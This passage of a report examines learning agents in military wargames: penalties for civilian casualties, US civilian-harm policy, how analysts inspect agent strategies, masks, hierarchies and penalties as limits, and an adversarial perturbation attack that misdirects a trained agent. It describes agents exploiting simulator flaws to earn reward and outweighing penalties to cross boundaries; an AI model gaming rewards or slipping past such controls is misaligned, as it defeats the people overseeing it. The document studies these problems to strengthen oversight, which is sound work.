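Many commanders would also object to the mixture. In 100 attacks, the 20 with the heavy weapon cause 60 of the 100 expected casualties, and nothing about those 20 targets justifies the difference. The law of war applies to each attack separately, so care in 80 attacks doesn't excuse carelessness in another. Each attack's expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage expected from it.

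The average limit works better when some targets matter more than others. If one target in five is worth 30 points, the heavy weapon adds 9 points against those targets and only 3 against the rest, so the agent saves it for the important ones. A penalty of between 1.2 and 3.6 points per casualty has the same effect. A ban on the heavy weapon would lower the chance of destroying an important target from 90% to 60%.

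How much the agent can observe may matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose half the targets have civilians nearby. At those targets, the heavy weapon causes six casualties and the light one causes one. Neither causes any elsewhere. The averages are the same as before, and each casualty deducts 1 point.

Under the same penalty for civilian casualties, an agent causes a sixth as many when it can see which targets have civilians nearby. An agent without this information uses the heavy weapon everywhere, because the heavy weapon scores 6 on average and the light one scores 5.5. This causes three casualties per attack. An agent that can see the civilians uses the light weapon near them, where the light weapon scores 5 and the heavy one scores 3, and uses the heavy weapon elsewhere. This causes an average of 0.5 casualties per attack, and the agent still succeeds 75% of the time.

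An agent could also appear careful for reasons that have nothing to do with civilians. If the aircraft could drop either one heavy bomb or up to three light ones, with each extra light bomb dropped only after a miss, the light bombs would succeed 93.6% of the time and cause about 0.8 casualties on average. An agent with no penalty for casualties would still choose the light bombs, as long as the delay penalty for each extra attempt was less than about 0.64 points. If the designer raised the delay penalty above that level, the agent would switch to the heavy bomb and casualties would almost quadruple. To find out whether training had taught an agent to protect civilians, an analyst would have to change the penalty for casualties and see whether the agent's choices changed too.

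### What US policy requires

Since December 2023, the US Department of Defense's department-wide instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* has required the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to include civilian harm in wargames and in studies of what forces the country needs. Staffs planning an operation must consider it at every step, including when they wargame possible courses of action, and their criteria for comparing those courses must reflect it. Where practicable, their picture of the area must include how many civilians live there and how they move about.

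The instruction's provisions on wargaming don't mention learning agents or set a standard for how a simulator should represent civilians. The OpSim experiments came before the instruction, and a laboratory test of a fictional battle probably falls outside it anyway.

Goecks and colleagues list ammunition, casualties, equipment losses and fuel as OpSim's measures for ranking plans. If those casualties are only military, a staff using such a tool to plan a real operation would have to assess the danger to civilians separately before choosing a plan.

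A full assessment would have to consider more than deaths near a target. The *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), which the instruction helps to carry out, includes infrastructure and essential services in its definition of the civilian environment. A strike on a power station, for example, could shut down a hospital's operating theatres without killing anyone on the spot. The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose tasks included using modelling and simulation to study what protecting civilians would require in future wars.

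The instruction was still formally in force in April 2026, but much of the organisation supporting it no longer existed. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Secretary of the Army proposed scrapping both the instruction and the action plan in February 2025. The acting head of policy separately proposed closing the center or cutting it heavily. The Secretary of War had not announced a decision by April 2026.

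The steering committee for the US Defense Department's plan to reduce civilian harm last met in December 2024. The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence lost many of its staff and leaders. By the end of September 2025, the department had fully achieved none of the plan's 11 objectives. Only three of the ten combatant commands, which run US military operations, showed that they had even partly covered the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans.

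Federal law requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and to comply with it, so the department can't abolish the instruction without replacing it. A separate law requires the center, and in May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal that law. When the Inspector General recommended a plan for complying with the law, the Under Secretary of War for Policy disagreed that a plan was necessary and replied that reviews of the center and the policy were under way.

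The US research organisation CNA ran a tabletop exercise for human players about a large war in the Indo-Pacific in the near future, and described it in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (2026). In six situations, the players worked out what intelligence and planning a commander would need to limit civilian harm during intense fighting, and how to assess the effects on civilians. The same situations could be used to train a learning agent, but somebody would first have to estimate how many people each attack would hurt and decide how much that should count against the mission.

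## How closely could analysts inspect the strategies?

Developers could replay everything their agents did but had few ways to find out why. Most inspected a strategy by watching recordings and comparing average results. An experiment with a strategy game suggests that people miss most of an agent's faults even when they can see its calculations.

### What there is to inspect

A recording shows where each unit went, what it fired at and in what order, but only for one battle. If an agent uses a simulator exploit in one battle out of 50, an analyst who watches ten recordings has an 82% chance of missing it.

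Summary statistics cover many battles but don't show the tactics. An average loss of two units could mean that Blue loses two every time, or that it loses ten in one battle out of five and none in the rest. Small samples add to the uncertainty. Park and colleagues took their statistics for the final OpSim agent from ten battles, all of which Blue won. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would still win ten in a row about 6% of the time. Their computer ran nearly 3,000 battles an hour during training, and at that speed 100 test battles would take about two minutes.

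The policy network contains the whole rule for choosing actions, but as numbers that nobody can read as a plan. The OpSim network also has a memory, so its choices can depend on earlier events and on what the units detect now. An analyst can still test a network by changing one input and seeing whether the action changes.

Analysts need experiments because different causes can produce the same successful plan. For example, a tank company that always halts behind a ridge before a successful attack may do so because the ridge hides it from Red's guns, or because Blue's artillery needs time to fire first. The halt may also be left over from early training and make no difference to the result. To find out, the analyst could remove Red's guns in one set of battles and Blue's artillery in another, and check whether the company still halts in each.

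Those tests would show what triggers the halt in a given situation, but the analyst needs a record of the training to find out which rewards reinforced halting.

### Filming the agent as it learned

Park and colleagues made a partial record of how the OpSim agent's tactics changed during training. They filmed the agent before training and after 9 million, 126 million and 285 million steps, choosing points at different levels of its average score. They used the films to connect each rise in the score with a tactic, beginning with the helicopter attacks. An analyst could use the same method to look for exploits, starting where the score jumps suddenly.

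About 390,000 battles separate the second film from the third, and another 530,000 separate the third from the fourth. The agent could have started using the northern route around Red at any time in that last interval. It might also have tried other tactics and dropped them between films.

Choosing the moments by score can also miss changes in an agent's behaviour that leave its score level. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), a study of simulated cyber attackers, found that developers who looked only at rewards could not see some training problems, such as a policy that collapsed too early. Saving the OpSim policy every 10,000 battles would have produced about 95 versions. A program could have compared the routes and weapons in each, and people could then have watched the versions where something changed.

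Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that developers often discover exploits only by carefully examining the policy after training. They give the tanks on impassable ground as an example. During training, a developer who watches only the score can't tell an exploit from a good tactic.

Goecks and colleagues called visualisation tools essential for finding unintended behaviour and said they needed more of them. They had begun sending live data from *StarCraft II* to a shared virtual-reality display, where several people could examine an agent's plan together. Earlier research had found that headsets can improve people's understanding of spatial information, so the display might help an officer notice a tank in the wrong place, but the researchers didn't report testing this.

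### Displays for planners and trainers

The US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center built displays to explain the maritime agents that Rinuado and colleagues later tried to improve. It designed them for mission planners and for the people training the agents.

| Display | Question it can help answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Charts of training results | Did the agent improve, and did it stop improving? | Which behaviour made the difference |
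| Heat maps of the agent's paths | Where does the agent usually go? | When and why it goes there |
| Pictures of the network's weights | Which connections in the network are strongest? | Whether those connections change a decision |
| Graphs of ablation tests | How much worse does the agent do without one part? | Parts that can replace each other |

Weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs, are easy to misread. Suppose one input is a sensor's range, up to 30,000 metres, and another is a damage level from 0 to 2. A weight of 0.0001 on the range can add up to 3 to the calculation, while a weight of 1 on the damage level can add at most 2. The damage weight looks 10,000 times as important but can have less effect. Park and colleagues avoided this problem in OpSim by converting every input to a similar scale. Even then, later layers can strengthen or cancel what the first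 layer does.

An ablation test removes something, such as one of the agent's inputs, and measures the change in performance. It gives stronger evidence than a picture of the weights because it shows an effect on the result. But suppose an agent receives both the distance to an enemy ship and the strength of its radar signal, and can tell from either how close the ship is. The agent wins 80% of its battles with both inputs, 80% with either one alone, and 40% with neither. An analyst who removed the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Checking for this takes a lot of work because 37 inputs per unit, as in OpSim, form 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three.

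The center asked prospective users what they needed and built prototype displays for them to comment on. That should make the displays more relevant, but people may like a display that doesn't help them find mistakes. The center's summary of the project doesn't mention any test of whether the displays helped planners understand the agent better.

In the British Red Force Response project, Chance and colleagues wanted a Blue commander to understand why a Red plan worked and what was new about it. They built an interactive heat map that combines unit positions from many battles and lets the user switch individual units on and off. A second tool plays back a single battle.

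Heat maps and the playback tool work best together. A heat map might show Red fighters in the north and the south equally often. This could mean that Red splits its fighters in every battle, or sends them all north in half the battles and all south in the other half. Blue would need to prepare differently for each, and playing back a few battles would show which Red was doing. The playback tool also showed the order in which Red attacked its targets.

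Chance and colleagues say the tools gave them "deep insight" and a high level of understanding of why Red's tactics succeeded. The tools support their account of what Red did. Their explanations, such as the claim that Red's fighters had learned to protect the satellite ground station, are less certain because neither tool lets the user change the battle and see what happens.

Analysts also can't use the tools to establish whether a plan is new. The curiosity reward in the coastal battle measured only what was new to a neural network, which could include a manoeuvre every officer knows. Someone still has to compare the plan with doctrine and with the plans a staff would normally write. The developers didn't report testing whether officers predicted or countered Red's attack any better with the tools.

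### Newer ways to explain a plan

More recent tools are designed to explain an agent's choices as well as display them. Kitware developed *MIXTAPE* with Penn State University for the US Army. The tool divides an agent's reward into its components throughout a battle, so a user can see, for example, when the agent gives up progress towards an objective to fight.

A chart of the separate rewards could have saved Corbett some trouble, because it would have shown at once how his infantry agent earned points without killing anyone. But such a chart shows only what the reward function includes, so if the function ignores fuel or civilians, the chart won't show how the agent affected them.

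*MIXTAPE* also draws a policy as a diagram of situations and the events that lead from one to another. According to Kitware, this was especially useful for understanding failures. Another part of the tool compares activity inside the agents' networks to identify which agents are coordinating. Kitware includes controlled user studies in its development plan but gives no results from them, so it isn't clear whether commanders find more mistakes with the tool than without it.

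Analysts can also compare an agent's choices with the alternatives. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) describes a chart, based on 1,000 episodes, of the average reward for the actions a simulated fighter chose and for others it could have taken. Slowing down generally earned less than other actions, which helps explain why the agent rarely does it, but an average can hide the few moments when slowing down would be right. The method would also be harder to use for a whole force, which has far more possible moves to compare.

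A third approach is to look for causes. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes software that uses a causal model to write short statements about an agent commanding a squad of marines to defend a base in *StarCraft II*. The user reads the statements after the battle. Charles River Analytics, one of DARPA's SCEPTER contractors, developed the method.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) looks for causes and effects in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game for AI research. Experts first choose features of the game that people can understand, such as the number of long-range units on each side. A statistical model then estimates whether changing one feature would change another if the rest stayed the same. When the effect is clear enough, the program draws an arrow between the two features. Together, the arrows form a map of the strategy.

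The map depends on the experts choosing every feature that matters. In MicroRTS they chose unit counts, which leave out the units' positions. Such a map could show that Red's losses rise when Blue has more tanks, but it couldn't explain why the tanks went around Red's northern flank. Some arrows may also reflect the game's rules more than the agent's strategy, because more tanks would probably help any competent player. The experts who tried the tool found it useful for inspecting high-level strategies, but the study was exploratory and relied on their opinions.

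### Tests with people

People's opinions of an explanation are weak evidence that they have understood the agent, because they can find a summary clear even if it is wrong. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) summarised long series of actions in *StarCraft II* as a few strategies. Participants in its user study rated how explainable the strategies seemed.

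Asking people to predict what the agents will do is a better test. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports such an experiment with non-military tasks. Participants answered fewer questions correctly when the explanation described each agent alone than when it showed how the agents depended on one another and separated what was certain to happen from what might happen. Showing how agents depend on one another matters for wargames too, because a tank company's move may make sense only to someone who knows what the artillery is doing.

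The most relevant experiment tested whether people could find an agent's mistakes. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised for discussing soldiers' performance after training. Reviewers ask what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what they can learn from it. DARPA partly funded the research.

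The 65 participants had each played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. They watched a learning agent play a modified *StarCraft II* game in which two sides send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. The agent chose its moves by predicting what would happen next, and participants could see some of its predictions.

The researchers selected two of the agent's decisions, each with five known faults. In one fault, the agent predicted that the enemy would produce two soldiers of one type in a single round, although the enemy had only one building that could make them and it could make only one per round. Participants had between 10 and 40 minutes to find the faults in each decision.

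Everyone saw the same explanation. The 32 people who did not use after-action review described what the agent had done and then searched the explanation in any order they liked. The 33 who used it also had to say why they thought the agent had made its choice and what they would change. They worked through the explanation one row at a time and could label the problems they found.

| Average per person | With after-action review | Without it |
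|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

After-action review clearly helped participants find faults. Those who used it found about three times as large a share of the faults as those who didn't. Khanna and colleagues say users were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an average odds ratio. Users also spent significantly longer on the task, so extra time may account for some of the improvement. In earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the review helped them organise their thoughts, and some used it to show that an agent's predictions were wrong.

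Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of the problems they reported were false alarms. The task was easier than a real inspection. The researchers told participants that the agent would lose and instructed them to look for problems. They had also exaggerated some of the faults after people in trial sessions rarely noticed them.

Military analysts might do better, since they would know more about tactics and could take longer than a two-hour session. But the agent in this experiment made explicit predictions that people could check against the rules of the game, while the OpSim agent chose actions directly without producing a forecast. The experiment also tested whether people could find errors in an agent's predictions, which is a different task from finding a simulator exploit, because an agent's predictions may be entirely correct within a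 faulty simulation.

Delayed results make strategies even harder to inspect. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes people playing six games with advice from several AI systems. The players often failed to identify which actions had caused a failure. A staff reviewing a long battle has the same difficulty, since a defeat in the final hour may result from sending the reserve to the wrong place in the first hour.

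### More plans than people can read

A computer can produce battles much faster than people can examine them. Park and colleagues report that OpSim can run 270 Tiger Claw battles in just under three seconds when both sides follow written plans. At that rate, it could run about 216,000 battles in 40 minutes, the time a participant could spend on one decision in Khanna's experiment. An analyst who spent 40 minutes on each of the roughly 300 steps in a single OpSim battle would need 200 hours.

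More reviewers would help, but perhaps less than a simple calculation suggests, because people tend to miss the same things. If each reviewer had an independent 23% chance of finding a fault, nine reviewers would have a 90% chance of finding it between them. But in the experiment, one of the ten faults was missed by everyone who worked without after-action review, so adding more people who worked the same way might not have helped to find it.

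Software could do some of the inspection. Kitware has experimented with a model that describes an agent's behaviour from video of the game, and it hopes language models can eventually write after-action reviews automatically. A staff could then search thousands of battles for an exploit such as tanks crossing a river. But if the model described the river as a road, the staff would miss the exploit, so people would still have to check a sample of the descriptions against the recordings.

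Analysts who can't read every plan must rely on a small selection. SCEPTER, for example, sends human reviewers a few of its surrogate's best plans. Suppose an engine produces 10,000 plans and a staff has time to read 50. If 1% of the plans depend on an error in the simulator, there is about a 60% chance that 50 plans chosen at random would include none of them. Reading the 50 highest-scoring plans would be a better way to find errors that inflate the score, but the staff would never see a good plan that the engine had wrongly ranked low.

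Participants in Khanna's experiment saw only five of the 20 actions that the agent had considered in detail: the two it ranked highest, the two it ranked lowest and one from the middle. The agent had already discarded other actions, and even the researchers couldn't inspect all of those. But the researchers had made sure that the actions shown contained evidence of every fault they wanted participants to find. A staff reading an engine's best plans couldn't be sure that those plans contained evidence of all the engine's important faults.

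## How were the agents' strategies limited?

People miss most of an agent's faults, so a staff also needs ways to prevent it from doing certain things. Developers have removed forbidden actions from the agent's choices, left part of the fighting to scripts, and deducted points for unwanted behaviour. Deducting points is less strict than removing an action, because the agent may still take the action if it earns enough points to outweigh the penalty.

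### Removing forbidden actions

A policy network gives each possible action a probability. Action masking sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero, whatever the agent has learned, and scales up the others. Suppose an agent would order a tank company to fire 50% of the time, advance 30% and wait 20%. If a mask removes firing, the company advances 60% of the time and waits 40%.

One such rule in OpSim prevents units from firing at targets they haven't detected. It doesn't ensure that the sensors identify targets correctly, so it still permits firing at a Blue vehicle that they mistake for a Red one.

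In the original *StarCraft II* version of Tiger Claw, Goecks and colleagues changed the Blue units so that they wouldn't fight, even in self-defence, unless the player or agent ordered it. But in the version that Dabholkar and colleagues used in 2024, every order to move was also an order to attack. To reduce the number of choices, they had shortened the list of orders and cut the possible destinations from 65,536 points on the map to nine areas. The shorter list left out the more cautious option of moving without attacking.

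A mask also blocks individual actions, so an agent may reach the same result by other means. If a designer forbids firing into a town but allows units to enter it, the agent can still occupy the town and draw Red's fire there. The designer has to foresee this and forbid entry too.

The best evidence for masks comes from the German battalion simulator, ReLeGSim, where masking made the agent follow its plan after rewards and penalties had failed to do so. However, masking also makes the agent less able to adapt. If Red blocks the planned route, the mask may have removed the only moves that could save a company.

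### Scripts under a learned manager

A hierarchical design limits an agent by giving it fewer kinds of decision. In the Atlatl agent that Black and Darken built, the learned manager only picks areas, and scripts make the other decisions. A unit outside its area moves towards it, but attacks first if an enemy is in range. Inside the area, the unit follows a standard Atlatl script that uses only information about the area and any targets in neighbouring hexagons.

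An analyst can read these rules before the game and work out what the units will do for any area the manager chooses. But the manager can't order its units to hold fire, and nothing prevents it from sending them somewhere they can't survive. It also can't call off a bad attack halfway, because it chooses a new area only when all its surviving units have reached the old one.

The manager's average score of about 490 measures only how well it played from starting positions it had trained on. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, each of the five managers trained on ten starting positions, which the simulator repeated in turn. Each was then tested in 100,000 games on the same ten positions, or about 10,000 games per position. The five managers' averages ranged from 13 to 692. When every game had a new random starting position, Black couldn't train a manager that beat the script.

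Black and Darken also tried giving one agent several complete behaviours to choose from. The largest version had four scripted behaviours and four learned ones. Before each move, a separate network for each behaviour predicted the final score it would lead to, and the agent used the behaviour with the highest prediction. On small boards with two to four units a side, the agent averaged 130.5 points, 62.6% more than the best single script. It chose a scripted behaviour about three-quarters of the time.

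A staff could limit an agent's strategies by letting it choose only from scripted behaviours that officers had approved. Each move would then come from an approved behaviour, but the agent might still combine moves into a sequence that no officer had approved. For example, an aggressive script could lead a unit towards Red, and a cautious one could then halt it in front of Red's guns.

Black and Darken consider it an advantage that developers can add behaviours without validating them first. That may raise the score, but it weakens control, because the agent will use a badly behaved model whenever that model has the highest predicted score. The worst of the eight models averaged −103 points when it played alone, and the agent still chose it 1.9% of the time.

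### The three-level hierarchy

*Mastering the Digital Art of War* then combined these ideas. A commander assigned areas to managers, managers assigned smaller areas to operators, and each operator moved one unit. At every level, the agent chose among several scripted and learned behaviours. The test consisted of 10,000 random battles on 20-by-20 hexagon boards, with nine to 27 units a side.

In the first tests, the full hierarchy averaged −949 points, while the standard script, with no commander or manager above it, averaged +94. Black also tested other combinations. In the table, "mixed" means the level could choose among its scripted and learned behaviours.

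| Commander | Manager | Operator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Standard script | +94 |
| Script favouring cities | Script favouring cities | Script favouring cities | −9 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Standard script | −152 |
| Balanced script | Mixed | Standard script | −278 |
| Balanced script | Mixed | Mixed | −916 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Mixed | −921 |
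| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | −949 |
| Learned | Learned | Learned | −1,670 |

Black suggests several causes. Bad decisions at higher levels may have led to worse ones at lower levels, and he had tuned the parts separately but not together. He had also cut the manager's options from 49 areas to nine while enlarging the boards and allowing unlimited starting positions.

Judging by the table, the operators were the largest problem. Replacing the mixed operators with the standard script raised the average score by 638 points under a mixed manager and by 769 under a scripted one. The upper levels also hurt performance, since the standard script scored 246 points less under a scripted commander and manager than when it fought alone.

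Choosing among behaviours had worked well on small boards, and so had a learned manager with scripted units, but combining the two failed. Limits may also fail to carry over, so a developer who has shown that an operator respects a limit would need to test that again once a manager and a commander are giving the orders.

### When every level learns

In a feudal hierarchy, each level learns to give orders to the one below and rewards it for carrying them out. *Room Clearance with Feudal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains a principle of this design called reward hiding. Only the top commander receives the simulation's score, so the lower levels can concentrate on their orders.

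Reward hiding makes it harder to impose a limit through the score. Suppose the simulation deducts points for every house destroyed, and a commander orders a company to reach a bridge. The company earns its full reward for arriving, even if it shells a village on the way. The commander loses points and may stop ordering companies to that bridge, but the company never learns to go around the village. To prevent the shelling, the designer would have to include the penalty in the company's own reward or mask the action so that the company can't choose to fire on the village.

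*Feudal MADRL Frameworks* (Starken, 2024) describes a multi-agent deep reinforcement learning (MADRL) design that gives follower agents a boundary. A leader assigns each follower a task and an area, and the follower earns its reward for completing the task inside that area. Starken tested the design on a puzzle about arranging ones and zeros. The feudal agents solved all 1,000 test puzzles when they kept some randomness in their choices, and 942 when they always took their top-rated action. Four other designs solved none.

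The puzzle shows that a leader can coordinate followers, but it provides no evidence about whether a follower would stay in its area when a valuable target was just outside. The gap between 942 and 1,000 suggests that developers should test an agent's limits with the same randomness setting they will use later.

Feudal hierarchies have done less well in wargames. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy* (Rood, 2022) compared one with an ordinary learning agent in increasingly complicated games at the Naval Postgraduate School. The hierarchy didn't reach the performance that large wargames require. Two years later, Black's hierarchy, which used a different design, also fell short, so there is still little reason to expect hierarchies of learning agents to make large battles manageable.

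### Penalties as boundaries

The British agent in the coastal battle lost 10 points for leaving the area and earned 5 for an attack. How strongly the penalty discouraged leaving depended on how often the simulator applied it. If it deducted the 10 points only once, a unit could gain points by leaving whenever that allowed it more than two extra attacks, but if it deducted them at every step outside, no attack could make up for the loss.

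The Army's penalty for straying from a goal grew with distance, but the agent could make up the lost points. In 2021, Goecks and colleagues deducted 0.01 points per kilometre per step, so a company that spent 20 steps 5 km farther away than necessary lost 1 point, which it could recover by destroying one Red unit. In the later version, the agent sent the tank company along the northern route around Red, even though the detour would have lost points whether or not the company had an assigned goal.

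That flexibility is useful for an ordinary detour but unsuitable for representing a national border, because the agent will cross whenever it expects the gain to exceed the penalty.

Penalties can also stop working at certain scores, as one in *Mastering the Digital Art of War* shows. Black wanted the managers to choose different areas, so he deducted 25 points from any manager that chose the same area as another. Leaving aside a bonus at the end of the game, a manager's reward was

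Reward = max(score − penalty, 0) × (current strength ÷ original strength)

The score covers everything the manager's units have done since its last decision. The table shows how much the manager loses by choosing the same area.

| Score | Strength left | Reward with separate areas | Reward with the same area | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| 60 | 50% | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
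| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| −40 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty shrinks as the manager's units take losses, and it disappears when they are doing badly. This does little harm when the rule is about spreading out, but if a developer used the same formula to protect civilians, an agent that was already losing would receive no penalty for ignoring them.

Penalties can also slow training, as Livermore's maze test showed. Even when a penalty works as intended, the designer must choose its size, and changing the size can suddenly change the agents' behaviour, as it can with penalties for civilian casualties.

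### Accrediting a learned opponent

Rood examined how a learning agent that replaces the people who play the enemy (Red) can spoil a wargame even when it stays within all its limits. Other experiments suggest some of the ways this could happen. Blue's officers would learn to prepare for an impossible attack if Red drove tanks over impassable ground, and they would learn very little if Red acted at random whenever Blue started in an unfamiliar position. If the game is meant to help test a new weapon, either fault could make the weapon look better or worse than it is.

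Rood proposed putting such agents through the Defense Department's process of verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a model works as its designers specified. Validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision to accept it for that use.

The process suits a scripted opponent better than a learned one. Reviewers can compare a script with its specification line by line. With a learned opponent, they can check the reward function and the training program, but nobody specified the tactics that the training was supposed to produce. Reviewers therefore have to rely mostly on validation, which depends on how many situations they try.

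Approval should also apply to a single trained policy rather than to the training method, because Cannon and Goericke got both good and bad agents from identical training. If a staff accredited a good agent and then retrained it after a software update, the retrained agent could be bad.

Even so, accreditation would require an official to state what the agent is for, which masks and penalties do not. A staff then couldn't quietly judge a war plan with a Red agent that was approved for training lieutenants.

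### Disturbing what the agent observes

Tests usually give an agent accurate information, but an enemy may tamper with it. Dabholkar and colleagues, from Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, tested what happens when an attacker alters the information that reaches a trained Tiger Claw agent. The agent received an image of the map and 287 numbers about the units and the game. The attacker had a copy of the agent's network and could change both the image and the numbers.

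The attack calculates, for each input, whether a small increase or a small decrease would do more to turn the agent away from the action it currently prefers. It then moves every input by the same small amount:

Altered input = original input + ε × (+1 or −1)

ε (epsilon) is the size of the disturbance, which the researchers wanted to keep too small for a person looking at the map image to notice. They ran 100 battles at each size, on both Tiger Claw and the Fort Irwin scenario. In most cases, the median score fell steeply at an ε of only 0.05 or 0.08. They judged 0.1 the best compromise between harming the agent's performance and avoiding notice.

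At that size, the agent often sent Blue's units to parts of the Tiger Claw map with no Red troops. Blue's helicopters finished with 2% of their health, while Red's aircraft finished with 77%. At Fort Irwin, Blue retreated from Red's advance instead of pursuing it. Blue lost only slightly more units there than usual, but it did much less damage to Red.

In one Tiger Claw battle, the researchers compared the agent's preferred order with and without the disturbance at three steps. The disturbance redirected an attack to a different area at step 10, changed an attack into an order to do nothing at step 21, and changed an order to do nothing into an attack at step 100. The last change is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an agent having learned when to hold back.

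The test favoured the attacker by giving it a copy of the network, which few enemies would have. But the researchers used a fairly simple attack because stronger ones needed more computing power. The effect of small disturbances also varied a lot between battles. Since the attacker chose every change deliberately, the results don't show that ordinary sensor errors would do as much damage.

Partly trained agents resisted the attack better than fully trained ones. An agent trained for 1 million steps, compared with about 40 million for the full agent, made nearly the same choices with and without the disturbance, apparently because its orders depended so little on its observations. It also scored much lower in normal battles, so training agents less isn't a useful defence.

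These results cast doubt on any limit that developers have tested only under normal conditions. If an agent stays inside its boundary in 100 normal battles, that doesn't show it will do so when someone has altered the reports. A boundary learned from a penalty exists only in how the network ranks actions, and the attack changes that ranking.

A mask acts after the network has chosen an action, so it would block a forbidden order even if an attack had influenced that choice. Dabholkar and colleagues did not alter the mask in their attack because it only removes invalid actions. An enemy could get around some masks by feeding false data to the software that applies them. OpSim's firing rule relies on sensor reports, so it would permit a shot at a convincing false target. A rule against firing beyond a fixed line on the map would be harder to defeat, though it relies on accurate positions.

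Dabholkar and colleagues suggest adding software that detects altered reports, training agents on altered reports, and developing agents with certified resistance, but they did not test these defences in the study. Certified resistance means a mathematical proof that no disturbance below a stated size can change the agent's choice. The proof would not show that the original choice was acceptable, so an agent that reliably orders a reckless attack could still be certified.

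### Which limits were proved?

In these experiments, a mask or a fixed list of orders comes closest to a proven limit. Either one holds as long as the software has no errors and the information it uses is correct.

| Basis for the limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Built into the software | OpSim units can't fire before detecting a target; the German agent can't choose moves that break its plan; the Atlatl manager can only choose areas |
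| Tested only | The Atlatl manager chooses good areas, on ten repeated positions per manager; the agent with eight behaviours picks a suitable one, on small boards |
| Reward alone | British units stay in the coastal area; OpSim units stay near their goals; Atlatl managers choose separate areas; agents avoid losing their own units |

Some orders given to real commanders could go in the first row. Software could easily enforce the order that barred MacArthur from bombing north of the Yalu by removing every bombing order with a target beyond the river. An order to avoid provoking China would be much harder to enforce, because no list of coordinates covers everything that might provoke a government. A developer would have to estimate the danger of each action and deduct points for it, and the agent would then weigh those points against the value of winning.
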